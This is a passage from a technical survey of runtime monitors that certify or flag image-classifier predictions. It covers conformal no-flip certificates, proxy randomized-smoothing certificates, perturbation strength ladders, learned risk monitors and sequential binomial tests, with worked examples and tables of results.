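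An attacker who knows about the monitor could aim for a large radius. Liu and colleagues hoped to make this harder by using their observation that the radii follow a normal distribution, since the attacker's inputs would also have to match that distribution. The evidence that the radii are normally distributed is thin. In 25 of 34 networks, a statistical test on 100 radii found no clear departure from a normal distribution, which is weaker than showing that they follow one. A monitor that used the distribution caught every attack when the inputs arrived grouped by kind, but it did worse when the researchers shuffled them.

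The method's main limitation is computing time. On a network with only about 100 neurons, the complete verifier took 11 seconds per query, so computing one radius took more than a minute and a half. On the convolutional digit network, it did not finish within several days. The incomplete verifier took less than a second per query on the small network, and its nonzero radii were between 44% and 100% of the exact ones. A monitor with a fixed threshold needs only one query per input, which took about 0.2 seconds on the convolutional digit network and about 2 seconds on the CIFAR-10 networks. More accurate CIFAR-10 networks existed, but they used layer types that the verifiers of the time could not handle.

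Exact verification is still hard to scale. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes complete verifiers as taking exponential time and incomplete ones as too imprecise for deep networks. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) computes robustness radii for 1,000 MNIST digits 1.3 times faster by reusing what the verifier learned in earlier steps of the search. This speedup is useful but far smaller than a runtime monitor for a large network would need.

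Designers can avoid the problem by building a network with a small, known Lipschitz constant, but this does not help someone who has to monitor a network that already exists. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) cites one network built this way, LipNeXt-2B. For 41.2% of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, LipNeXt-2B gives the correct label with a proof that no change of Euclidean length up to 0.14 alters it. The proof needs only one run of the network.

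### A no-flip certificate from unlabelled images

In October 2026, Kalita and Singh turned the flip inequality into a low-compute runtime check for existing networks. The inequality requires ‖Δ‖, which can normally be measured only by making the perturbed copies. They instead use split-conformal prediction, a statistical technique, to estimate from other images how large the change usually gets. The procedure has four steps.

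1. Collect n images from the same source as the images the classifier will meet in operation. Kalita and Singh used 1,000.
2. Apply the six operators to each image and record R, which is √2 times the largest ‖Δ‖ among its six copies.
3. Choose a risk level β. Sort the recorded values and take the m-th smallest as the threshold q, where m is (n + 1)(1 − β) rounded up. With 1,000 images and β = 0.05, this is the 951st value.
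4. In operation, run the classifier once on the original input and certify the prediction if its margin is above q.

The calibration images don't need labels because R depends only on the logits. The monitor makes no perturbed copies in operation, so the check adds almost no computation to the prediction.

The probability that an image is certified and yet flips under at least one of the six operators is guaranteed to be at most β. If this happens to a new image, its margin is above q because the monitor certified it, and at most its own R by the flip inequality, so its R must be above q. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its R is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,001 values. An R above q must rank 952nd or higher, which covers only 50 of the 1,001 places, or just under 5%. The formal condition is exchangeability, meaning that every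 ordering of the images is equally likely.

Kalita and Singh tested the certificate in 84 runs, covering 28 combinations of network and image set with three random seeds each.

| Risk level β | Images certified | Certified but flipped | Runs exceeding β | Accuracy of certified images | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.6% | 0.00% | 0 of 84 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 0.05 | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0 of 84 | 98.9% | 82.6% |
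| 0.10 | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0 of 84 | 99.2% | 81.4% |

At β = 0.05, the guarantee limits flips among certified images to 5% of all images, not 5% of the certified ones. Since 23.2% of images were certified, more than a fifth of those could flip without violating the guarantee, but fewer than one in a thousand did. The certificate is this conservative because it assumes that every change in the logits points in the worst direction, and most do not.

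The high accuracy on certified images is not very surprising, because in operation the certificate is a cut-off on the margin, and predictions with large margins are more often correct anyway. Calibration provides a principled way to choose the cut-off and a guarantee about flips, but no guarantee of correctness. Most uncertified predictions are also correct.

The share of certified images also varies widely. At β = 0.05, the monitor certified 63.5% of STL-10 photographs for transformer networks but only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for convolutional ones. The share depends on how large the margins are compared with the changes the operators cause.

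For images that miss the threshold, Kalita and Singh bound the probability of a flip. For each operator, the bound is the share of calibration images whose √2 · ‖Δ‖ reaches the image's margin, plus a correction for the limited sample. Across all 84 runs, the observed flip rate never exceeded the bound in any of 5,040 groups of images with similar margins. On the convolutional networks, however, the bound averaged 27%, about five times the 5.4% of copies that actually flipped.

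The certificate certifies very few inputs under distribution shift. Kalita and Singh calibrated it on clean CIFAR-10 images and applied it to artificially corrupted ones, of which it certified between 0.02% and 0.8%. The threshold had been set on clean images, and few corrupted images had a margin large enough to pass it. CIFAR-10 was already a hard case for the certificate, which certified only 0.1% to 3.3% of clean images in the same runs.

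None of the certified corrupted images flipped, but at most eight per thousand were certified, so this is little evidence. The guarantee no longer applies, because corrupted images are not exchangeable with clean ones. If the corruption makes the logits more sensitive to the operators, q is too low. Whoever runs the system could restore the guarantee by recalibrating with unlabelled images from the new conditions. This would not enlarge the margins, so the share of certified images would probably stay small.

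### Proxy certificates against an attacker

The no-flip certificate covers six fixed operators and does not protect against an attacker who searches for a harmful change. In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues published a certificate that protects against such attackers and needs much less computation than earlier methods for existing networks. It builds on randomized smoothing, which classifies an input by a majority vote over noisy copies and calculates from the vote how far an attacker could move the input without changing the result. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, but their version runs the network 2,000 times per image.

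Their method replaces most of these runs with a proxy that takes little compute. The proxy adds noise to the input once, runs the network, and approves the prediction if the predicted class scores above a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers run the full smoothing procedure on a few hundred unlabelled images before deployment. They choose a threshold high enough that the proxy rarely approves the images that fail to get a certificate.

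The further an attacker can move the input, the less often the proxy can be allowed to wrongly approve clean images. According to smoothing theory, if the proxy approves a clean input with probability p and the noise has standard deviation σ, an attacker who moves the input a distance r can raise that probability to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, a rate of 1.6% can rise to 5%, so the researchers calibrate the proxy to 1.6% on clean images to keep wrongful approvals below 5% under attack. For r = 0.5 they have to calibrate it to 0.41%, which requires at least 244 calibration images and leads to many more rejections.

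This guarantees that, averaged over future inputs, the proxy approves an attacker-flipped prediction at most 5% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the network's weights, the clean input and the whole procedure, and chooses any change of Euclidean length up to r. It assumes that the attacker cannot see or control the random noise, or choose which clean images reach the system.

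The table shows results for a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet with r = 0.14. The number of runs includes those on the 50 noisy copies whose majority vote determines the label.

| Method | Images certified | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Proxy, then smoothing if the proxy rejects | 72.4% | 829 on average |

The combination certified slightly more images than smoothing alone only because it included those the proxy approved by mistake, which were 2.3% of the images. The proxy becomes less useful as r grows. At r = 0.5 it certified 29% of images, compared with 55% for smoothing, and at r = 0.75 it certified none. A version calibrated much more heavily, with 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image, still certified 38.9% at r = 0.75 with a transformer network.

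Another version needs only one run, on a noisy copy of the image, and takes both the label and the approval from that run. Its guarantee covers the label of the noisy copy, which can vary from one run to the next, rather than a fixed prediction for the image.

The researchers also attacked the proxies directly on CIFAR-10, using a method designed to break randomized smoothing. Wrongful approvals averaged below 5% at every distance tested, but each average covers only two calibrations. A single calibration can exceed the limit because the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets as well as inputs. On ImageNet, one transformer network reached 5.8% at r = 0.

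The averaging also hides differences between classes. On CIFAR-10 with r = 0.12, the full smoothing procedure could not certify about 12% of the approved cat and deer images, compared with 4% of the approved ship images. Some of these images may have been safe, since smoothing can fail to certify a stable prediction. But a system in which one class matters most would need a separate threshold for that class, which would require more calibration images.

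The guarantees of the October and November certificates hardly overlap. The proxy covers every direction, but only within a tiny radius of 0.14. Kalita and Singh's mild noise moves an image about 19 times as far, and brightening by 10% moves most of their photographs by about 18 units. The label of an image that passes the proxy could therefore still flip when the light changes. The no-flip certificate covers that change in brightness and the other five operators, but not a worst-case change of length 0.14. For a fixed camera with no likely attacker, the no-flip certificate fits better and needs one run instead of the proxy's 51. A service that accepts images from strangers has more reason to use the proxy.

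## Testing robustness with large perturbations

A stability test uses tiny perturbations, which leave almost all the evidence in an image intact, so it shows only whether the label is close to changing. Suppose a classifier recognises porous welds by fine specks in the metal. On a sharp photograph, its logit margin may be large, and no tiny perturbation changes the label. Once grease on the lens blurs the specks away, the label changes, although an inspector could still recognise the weld by its shape. A robustness test applies that much blur to the sharp photograph and checks whether the label stays the same.

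### A ladder of strengths

The required operating range sets the limit on perturbation strength. A single copy perturbed to that limit would show only whether the label holds there, so the monitor makes copies at several strengths, called a strength ladder. *Deep Learning Based Multi-Level Classification for Aviation Safety* (2026) describes such ladders for bird-species classifiers. They run from no rain to 50% rain, from no noise to noise with a standard deviation of 0.40, and from full brightness down to 30%.

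At runtime the test has four steps.

1. Choose strengths between zero and the limit, including the limit itself.
2. Apply each strength to the original input, not to the previous copy, so that rounding errors do not build up.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the lowest strength at which the label changes.
4. Compare that strength with the limit. The prediction passes if no copy flips.

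The table shows invented results for two weld photographs, each with an average brightness of 150. The classifier has to work at an average brightness as low as 60, so the limit is 60% darkening.

| Darkening | Average brightness | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 150 | compliant | compliant |
| 12% | 132 | compliant | compliant |
| 24% | 114 | compliant | not compliant |
| 36% | 96 | compliant | compliant |
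| 48% | 78 | not compliant | compliant |
| 60% | 60 | not compliant | compliant |

Photograph A's label first flips at 48% darkening, so the change occurs somewhere between 36% and 48%. Both values are within the required range, so the prediction fails. Testing another copy at 42% would locate the change more precisely but could not alter the result.

### When the label flips and then returns

Photograph B's label changes at 24% and returns to the original at 36%. This photograph also fails the test, because the classifier is supposed to work at a brightness of 114. Testing only a single copy at the limit would have missed the change.

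A return like this cannot happen if the logits are linear functions of the input and the perturbation moves the input along a straight line, as darkening does. The region in which "compliant" has the highest score then has flat boundaries and is convex, so a straight line that leaves it never re-enters. A neural network's regions can have dents and gaps, so a straight line can leave and re-enter the same region several times.

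The perturbation may also follow a curved path. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) calculated how an image changes when the camera turns. In their example, different parts of a traffic sign pass over one pixel as the camera turns by up to 10°. The pixel goes from black to white and then to grey, so a larger turn can partly reverse the change made by a smaller one.

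If each copy gets a new random noise pattern, the original label can return by chance. The monitor can avoid this by scaling up a single noise pattern, or by making several copies at each strength and comparing the share of copies whose label flips.

A binary search saves time, but it can miss a flip if the original label returns at a stronger perturbation. On photograph B, a search that started at 36% would find the original label, move on to stronger copies and never test 24%, where the label flips. Even the full ladder would miss a flip that occurred only at 18%. Averages can also hide such flips. The accuracy of the bird classifiers fell steadily as the noise grew, but individual labels could still have flipped and returned.

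### What a flip at high strength means

A robustness test is meant to find label flips caused by fragile decisions. In such a case, the perturbed copy still contains enough evidence to classify it, and the classifier handles most copies of this kind, but its label for this input depended on something the perturbation weakened.

The perturbation may instead have removed the information needed to classify the input. For example, a blur wide enough to erase a crack makes a cracked weld look like a sound one, so no classifier could be expected to keep the right label.

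The copy may also keep the evidence intact but be unlike anything in the training data. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a network that correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor" but changed the label to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the image, even though the tumour was still visible. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that convolutional networks seemed to base their predictions on the pattern of the masked areas, not on the rest of the image. The masking method also matters. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), a ResNet-50 network withstood masking much better when its layers ignored the missing region than when black or grey filled it.

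To tell these explanations apart, the designer can run the ladder before deployment on inputs that the classifier is known to label correctly. The next table gives invented results for 500 compliant and 500 non-compliant welds, all of which the classifier labels correctly at full brightness. Inspectors also judged the darkened copies.

| Darkening | Compliant welds that flip | Non-compliant welds that flip | Copies inspectors judge correctly |
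|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1% | 1% | 99% |
| 24% | 2% | 1% | 99% |
| 36% | 3% | 2% | 98% |
| 48% | 5% | 3% | 98% |
| 60% | 45% | 2% | 97% |

At 48% darkening, only one in twenty compliant welds flips, so the flip of photograph A is unusual and probably reflects a fragile decision. A first flip at 60% would reveal little about a particular photograph, since almost half of the compliant welds flip at that level. The inspectors still judge 97% of those copies correctly, so the darkening has not destroyed the evidence. If their accuracy had collapsed along with the classifier's, the flips would more likely be due to lost evidence.

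The flips at 60% are also almost all in one direction, which suggests that darkness itself makes the network more likely to predict "not compliant". Sridhar and colleagues measure this skew with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how often the network predicts each class on altered and on original inputs. If q is a class's share of predictions on the altered inputs and p its share on the originals, the divergence is the sum of q·ln(q/p) over all classes. In the example, the share of "compliant" labels falls from 50% to 49% at 48% darkening and to 28.5% at 60%, so the divergence rises from 0.0002 to about 0.1. The divergence would stay at zero if equal numbers of welds flipped in each direction, so it can't replace the flip rates.

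The right response to a high flip rate depends on whether inputs like the perturbed copies occur in service. If the factory can get as dark as the 60% copies, the classifier does not meet its requirement, and the designer should retrain it or narrow the permitted range. Black squares would never occur on a brain scan in a clinic, so in that case the designer should change the perturbation. Sridhar and colleagues found that a linear correction of the logits, preferably fitted separately for each amount of masking, often reduced the skew. The networks' outputs therefore often still contained usable evidence.

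The reference inputs need to be ones the classifier gets right, because a flip on a misclassified input may correct the mistake. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025), stronger corruption did more damage to answers that were originally correct but moved some originally wrong answers towards the right one. Pooled accuracy can also hide failures. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (Dikmen, 2026) tested every way of moving one unit of the input signal by 5 milliseconds in 100 recordings. Average accuracy rose from 84.00% to 84.54%, yet 13 of the 84 correctly classified recordings could be made to fail, and five recordings accounted for 93% of the harmful changes. These perturbations were tiny, but the same problem can arise when perturbations are made progressively stronger, so it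 is better to count how many inputs flip than to pool the results for all the perturbed copies.

A low flip rate among correct predictions shows only that a flip is unusual. Establishing that a flip indicates a wrong label also requires comparing that rate with the flip rate among known errors.

### Monitors trained on degraded images

Testing three kinds of perturbation at five strengths each takes 15 extra runs of the classifier for every input. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, do this work before deployment instead. They degrade images, measure how well the classifier performs on them, and train a second network to predict the risk from the live image.

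The researchers tested this on a classifier that reads German speed-limit signs with 98% accuracy. They simulated haze by blending each pixel x with a haze colour C, so that x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC, and simulated blur by averaging neighbouring pixels. Each effect had five levels, including zero. After looking at the results, they reduced the strongest levels to avoid unrealistic images. Applying all 25 combinations to 4,110 photographs produced 102,750 images.

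The researchers then measured the classifier's accuracy on each of the 25 sets and gave every image in a set the same risk label.

| Classifier's accuracy on the set | Response of the vehicle | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | normal operation | 15 |
| 40% to 70% | limited top speed | 7 |
| below 40% | stop or hand over to a person | 3 |

The second network learned to predict these labels from the images alone. In operation it receives the same image as the classifier and needs only one run. It chose the right label for 92% of the test images.

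That result is promising but easy to overrate. A monitor that always output "normal operation" would score 60%, because 15 of the 25 sets have that label. The test images contained the same two effects at the same strengths as the training images. The researchers also split the degraded images at random, so versions of one photograph could appear in both training and testing. The test therefore gives little evidence of how the monitor would perform with real fog or a greasy lens.

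The labels also describe viewing conditions, not individual predictions. The classifier may misread up to 30% of the signs in a set labelled "normal operation", and it reads many signs correctly in the sets that call for a lower speed. A ladder can find one fragile sign on a clear day, which this monitor would miss, but the monitor can recognise haze already in the live image, whereas a ladder only adds more. Vardal and colleagues note that choosing the thresholds means trading missed hazards against false warnings, and suggest requiring several high-risk images before the monitor issues a warning.

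The number of sets grows quickly, from 25 with two effects to 125 with three and 625 with four. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem, although its tool tests models before deployment and is not a runtime monitor. A classifier that is right on 90% of images under one perturbation and 80% under another would be right on 72% under both if the effects were independent, but often they are not. Three perturbations at six levels each, including zero, give 216 combinations. The tool runs the 91 that involve at most two perturbations, then uses their results to train a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) to predict the results for the other 125.

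Arif and colleagues tried this on five tasks, including recognizing traffic signs in images with darkening, video transmission errors and blur. More than 90% of the estimates were within 0.1 of the measured accuracy, though this figure includes the combinations used for training. When all three perturbations were at level 3 or above, the estimated average accuracy was off by up to 0.109. Labelling degraded sets for a monitor such as Vardal's could be much faster with these estimates, but an error of 0.1 could put a set on the wrong side of the 70% threshold.

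Other recent work covers how to evaluate and classify such monitors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates a learned monitor by how much it improves safety and how much it reduces the system's availability. These measures are more informative for an operator than 92% accuracy. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on vision-based aircraft landing, distinguishes monitors that check for the intended conditions of use from those that detect unusual inputs and those that detect inputs that lead to failures. Vardal's monitor recognises conditions but takes its labels from failure rates. No direct successor seems to have tested the design on natural haze or blur.

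### The runway-object classifier

Each type of perturbation needs its own required limit and ladder, because the same classifier can withstand one type and fail under another. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) examines an Airbus prototype that labels small grey images as aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. The prototype classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, and the researchers analysed only the correctly classified images.

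Elboher and colleagues used a verifier to check whole ranges of change instead of single altered copies of an input. For example, they checked whether any brightness shift between −0.1 and +0.1 changes the label, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A wider range contains every narrower one, so if the verifier finds a label change in one range, all wider ranges fail too. As the range widens, the result can therefore switch from safe to unsafe only once, even if the label changes and then changes back. This makes binary search valid, and it let them deduce about 60% of the answers without running the verifier.

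| Perturbation and largest change | Proved robust | Label change found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness, 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast, 10% | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast, 50% | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast, 90% | 241 | 901 | 3 |
| Noise, 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise, 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

The brightness and noise rows cover 1,097 images, because the analysis of the other 48 ran out of time.

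Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is much more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast, but the comparison is uneven. A brightness shift changes every pixel by the same amount, whereas the noise query allows the worst possible combination of 1,024 separate pixel changes. Noise of up to 0.05 per pixel includes a uniform shift of 0.05, so the classifier could not have been more robust to noise than to brightness at the same size. Random sensor noise would rarely produce the worst combination, so the figures do not show that a noisy camera is more dangerous than changing light.

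When noise up to 0.05 was combined with brightness shifts up to 0.4, the verifier found label changes for 533 images, compared with 325 for the noise alone and 109 for the brightness shift alone. Some of the additional images may have been vulnerable to noise alone, since the verifier left 537 of the noise-only queries undecided. Each query could take up to six hours, so this kind of check can assess a model before deployment but cannot run in a taxiing aircraft.

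The researchers planned to use a version of the verifier that produces proofs others can check. *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification* (2025) cites later papers by members of the group on producing such proofs and shortening them.

Durand and colleagues have since studied camera movement, which the Airbus study did not cover. For a classifier that predicts whether a runway is visible, they could certify only 16% of test images against camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% against rotations of 1°. The classifier's developers had not trained it for robustness. An image without a certificate may still be robust, because the method uses approximate bounds on each pixel, which become less accurate for larger movements. For handwritten digits, the certified share fell from 76% at 1° of sideways rotation to 25% at 5° and zero at 10°.

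Some failures came from how the test filled the edges of the rotated image. For CIFAR-10 photographs and rotations up to 2.5°, the certified share was 34% with black edges and 42% with repeated or mirrored image content. Kalita and Singh's 2° rotation also fills the exposed corners with black, so the corners rather than the rotation may have caused some of its flips.

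## From perturbed copies to a verdict on one prediction

After running the classifier on perturbed copies of an input, a monitor has a list of labels and confidences. It has to reduce the list to a score or a count, then decide whether to accept the prediction, flag it or abstain.

### Label stability, confidence deviation and the consistency score

Kalita and Singh summarise the copies with two averages. Let c be the softmax confidence on the original input and c₁ to c_K the confidences on its K perturbed copies. Label stability S is the share of copies that keep the original label. Confidence deviation D is the average change in the top confidence:

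D = (|c − c₁| + … + |c − c_K|) / K.

The consistency score C is a weighted sum of label stability and unchanged confidence:

C = αS + (1 − α)(1 − D), with α = 0.5.

The invented retinal scan had a confidence of 0.57, and its six copies had 0.55, 0.60, 0.49, 0.59, 0.52 and 0.53. The six differences add up to 0.24, so D is 0.04. Label stability was 0.67, so C is 0.81.

Flips affect C more than confidence deviation does. With six copies, one more flip lowers C by 0.08. Average confidence deviation was at most 0.075 in any of Kalita and Singh's 28 main combinations of network and image set, which lowers C by less than 0.04. Confidence deviation therefore mostly separates predictions with the same number of flips. Different values of S and D can give the same C. A prediction that keeps its label on five of six copies while its confidence moves by 0.21 on average also scores 0.81, so it makes sense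 to record S and D alongside C.

Confidence deviation is flawed because it compares the highest confidence on each input, regardless of which class has it. If noise turned the scan from "normal" at 0.57 into "drusen" at 0.57, the copy would add nothing to D. Label stability, the other half of the score, would still count the flip. The noisy copy of the invented scan is a milder case. Its top confidence fell by only 0.08, from 0.57 to 0.49, while the probability of "normal" fell by 0.15, from 0.57 to 0.42.

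Kalita and Singh tried two definitions without this flaw. One tracks the probability of the original class. The other uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the class probabilities. Both found errors on ordinary images about as well as the original definition, which had an AUROC of 0.819. The AUROC was 0.817 with the original-class probability and 0.828 with total variation. Choosing α on separate data left the result unchanged to three decimals.

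The definition of the consistency score mattered more for a deliberately broken model. The researchers left dropout on at a rate of 0.9, which randomly discards most of the features that feed the last layer. Only 25% of copies kept their label, yet the score was 0.48. Defining the score with total variation lowered it to 0.35.

Kalita and Singh trained the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network for only 50 steps and compared the network with a fully trained one. None of the definitions revealed that the first network was barely trained.

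| Last layer | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Label stability | Consistency score | Score with total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.921 | 0.963 | 0.943 | 0.955 | 0.942 |
| Trained for 50 steps | 0.793 | 0.255 | 0.909 | 0.945 | 0.937 |

The barely trained model makes more than twice as many errors, but its score is almost the same. It gives each of the ten classes a low probability, and these probabilities hardly change when the input does, so its confidence deviation is only about 0.02. Comparing mean confidence with accuracy reveals the problem, but this requires true labels, so developers have to do it before deployment.

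### A fixed threshold

The simplest decision rule flags a prediction when the number of flips reaches a threshold. To choose the threshold, the designer needs to know how often the number of flips would reach it by chance alone. If the monitor adds random noise, an input's flip rate is the probability that the prediction flips on a noisy copy. Suppose the designer considers a flip rate of 0.02 acceptable and one of 0.20 unacceptable. The binomial distribution then gives the error rates of any such rule.

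| Rule | Acceptable inputs flagged | Unacceptable inputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 copies, flag at 1 flip | 11% | 26% |
| 6 copies, flag at 2 flips | 0.6% | 66% |
| 30 copies, flag at 3 flips | 2.2% | 4.4% |

Six copies are too few to separate these two flip rates reliably. Thirty is the smallest number for which some threshold keeps both error rates at or below 5%.

The binomial calculation assumes that every copy is an independent random draw. Five of Kalita and Singh's six operators are fixed, so a second 2° rotation of the original image would produce the same copy and add no evidence. With fixed operators, the designer can still require that at most one of the six operators changes the label, but has to measure that rule's error rates on labelled data. Drawing the rotation angle or the brightness at random from a stated range would make the calculation valid.

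### A binomial test that can abstain

A fixed threshold always produces a verdict, even when the evidence is weak. The procedure Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter use in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) can abstain instead. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes it as based on a two-sided binomial test.

The monitor counts the two most frequent labels among the noisy copies. If both labels were equally likely, the split between them would behave like tosses of a fair coin. The monitor outputs the leading label only if a fair coin would rarely produce such a lopsided split, and otherwise abstains. With a 5% limit on the probability of such a split, the results for small numbers of copies are as follows.

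| Split between the two labels | Chance of a split at least this uneven with a fair coin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 2 | 69% | abstain |
| 5 to 1 | 22% | abstain |
| 6 to 0 | 3% | output the leading label |
| 8 to 2 | 11% | abstain |
| 9 to 1 | 2% | output the leading label |

The test has at most a 5% chance of outputting a label that is not the most likely one under noise. With 100 copies, a split of 61 to 39 is enough for a verdict. The test doesn't check whether this flip rate is tolerable, so a monitor that looks for fragile predictions also needs a limit on the flip rate. An attacker can force the monitor to abstain by pushing an input to where the vote is nearly even.

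### A sequential test

Most inputs need fewer than thirty copies. If the first fifteen all keep the label, a flip rate of 0.20 is already implausible. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald described in the 1940s, updates the evidence after every copy and stops once the evidence is strong enough.

The test keeps a running total, the logarithm of how many times more likely the results so far are at a flip rate of 0.20 than at 0.02.

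- Each flip adds ln(0.20/0.02) = 2.303.
- Each unchanged copy adds ln(0.80/0.98) = −0.203.

Let α be the permitted chance of flagging an acceptable input and β the permitted chance of clearing an unacceptable one. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and clears the input when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). With both error rates at 0.05, the bounds are ±ln 19, or ±2.944.

| Results so far | Total | Verdict |
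|---|---|---|
| 14 unchanged | −2.841 | continue |
| 15 unchanged | −3.044 | clear |
| 8 unchanged, then a second flip on the tenth copy | 2.982 | alarm |
| 9 unchanged, then a second flip on the eleventh copy | 2.779 | continue |
| 1 flip and 26 unchanged | −2.974 | clear |

The test clears an input if the first 15 perturbed copies all keep the original prediction, and raises an alarm if two of the first ten flip it. A single early flip does neither, but it raises the number of copies that must keep the prediction from 15 to 26 before the input is cleared.

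The actual error rates are below the permitted 5% because the total usually jumps past a bound instead of landing on it. The test wrongly flags about 2.3% of inputs with a flip rate of 0.02 and wrongly clears about 4.7% of those with a flip rate of 0.20. On average, it uses about 19 copies for acceptable inputs and 12 for unacceptable ones, compared with 30 for the fixed rule. It clears about three quarters of acceptable inputs after exactly 15 copies.

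Neither guarantee covers flip rates between 0.02 and 0.20. At a rate of about 0.08 the total does not tend to rise or fall, so the verdict depends heavily on luck. The test ends eventually, but a system with a deadline needs a maximum number of copies, after which the monitor can abstain.

### The test on label changes

In May 2018, Wang, Sun and colleagues applied Wald's test to label changes in perturbed copies (*Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*). They first measured how often the label changed across 1,000 copies of each image, each with small random changes. On handwritten digits, the label changed for 0.13% of the copies of correctly classified images, 3.7% for misclassified images, and between 4.9% and 10.4% for four kinds of attacked images.

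The flip rate of attacked inputs depends on the attack, so it is unknown for a new one. Wang and colleagues instead derived their limit from correctly classified inputs, whose flip rate they could estimate in advance. For digits, they used 0.17%, the upper end of the confidence interval for the average flip rate. They then applied a multiplier to this figure to set the unacceptable rate.

With both error rates set to 5%, the test cleared 96% to 98% of correctly classified digits but flagged only 54% to 69% of misclassified ones, depending on the multiplier. The 5% limit applies to errors in judging the flip rate, not errors in classification, so the test still clears misclassified digits whose predictions rarely flip.

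The reported numbers of copies also don't fit the stated settings. With a multiplier of 2, the acceptable and unacceptable rates are 0.17% and 0.51%. Each flip adds ln 3, or 1.10, so an alarm requires at least three flips, but the average at detection was 1.92 for one attack. Clearing an input that produces no flips should take more than 860 copies, but the reported average was 58. The test that produced these results was apparently less strict than the one described, so the 5% limits may not hold even for flip rates.

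Seven months later, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, used the same test but altered the network instead of the input. They made slightly changed versions of the network, for instance by reversing the sign of a few randomly chosen neurons' weights, and kept only versions with at least 90% of the original accuracy. They flagged an input as suspicious if too many versions gave it a different label. Preparing a version took 1 to 16 seconds, but this can be done before deployment. Running one took less than a millisecond.

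With sign reversal, the best of their four methods, the test needed an average of 74 versions for digits and 86 for CIFAR-10 photographs. It detected 96.4% of the attacked or misclassified digits and 90.6% of such photographs. However, it also flagged 10% of correctly classified digits and 26% of correctly classified photographs, although the permitted error rate was again 5%. This is probably largely because Wang and colleagues based the limit on the average flip rate of correctly classified inputs, and many individual inputs have a rate above the average. A limit at the 95th percentile of those inputs' flip rates would bring the false alarms closer to the intended rate, but the test would miss more errors.

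### Randomized smoothing

The rules so far evaluate the label given by the original classifier, f. Randomized smoothing, on which the proxy certificates build, replaces that label with the output of a smoothed classifier, which is the class that f predicts most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input. The monitor estimates that class from a sample of noisy copies. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) sets out the four steps of Cohen and colleagues' certification procedure.

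1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies and take the most common label, A.
2. Classify n new noisy copies and count how many receive label A. The copies from the first batch would bias the count, since they are the reason for choosing A.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound p on the true share of noisy copies with label A.
4. If p is 0.5 or less, abstain. Otherwise output A with the certified radius R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

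At the chosen confidence level, no change to the input with a Euclidean length below R can alter the smoothed classifier's label.

The proof is based on the classifier that is easiest to fool among all those that give label A to a share p of the noisy copies. When an attacker moves the input by a distance r, A's share falls most for a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For that classifier, the share drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). A keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which is true when r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

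This reverses the earlier calculation for a linear classifier by deriving a distance from the observed votes, rather than a flip probability from the distance to the boundary. If the boundary is flat and the vote share is known exactly, the radius equals the true distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

The noise has to be much larger than the changes it protects against. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, with networks trained on noisy images. An image is certified correct if the smoothed classifier labels it correctly with a radius of at least the size shown.

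| Noise σ | Radius | Correct on clean images | Certified correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but removes detail that the network needs, so accuracy falls.

A smoothing certificate covers the voting classifier, not the original one. The original classifier could label an image "not compliant" while labeling 90% of its noisy copies "compliant". The vote would then be stable, but the original label would have no certificate. A system that displays the original label next to the certificate gives its users false assurance, and it has to act on the vote to benefit from the guarantee.

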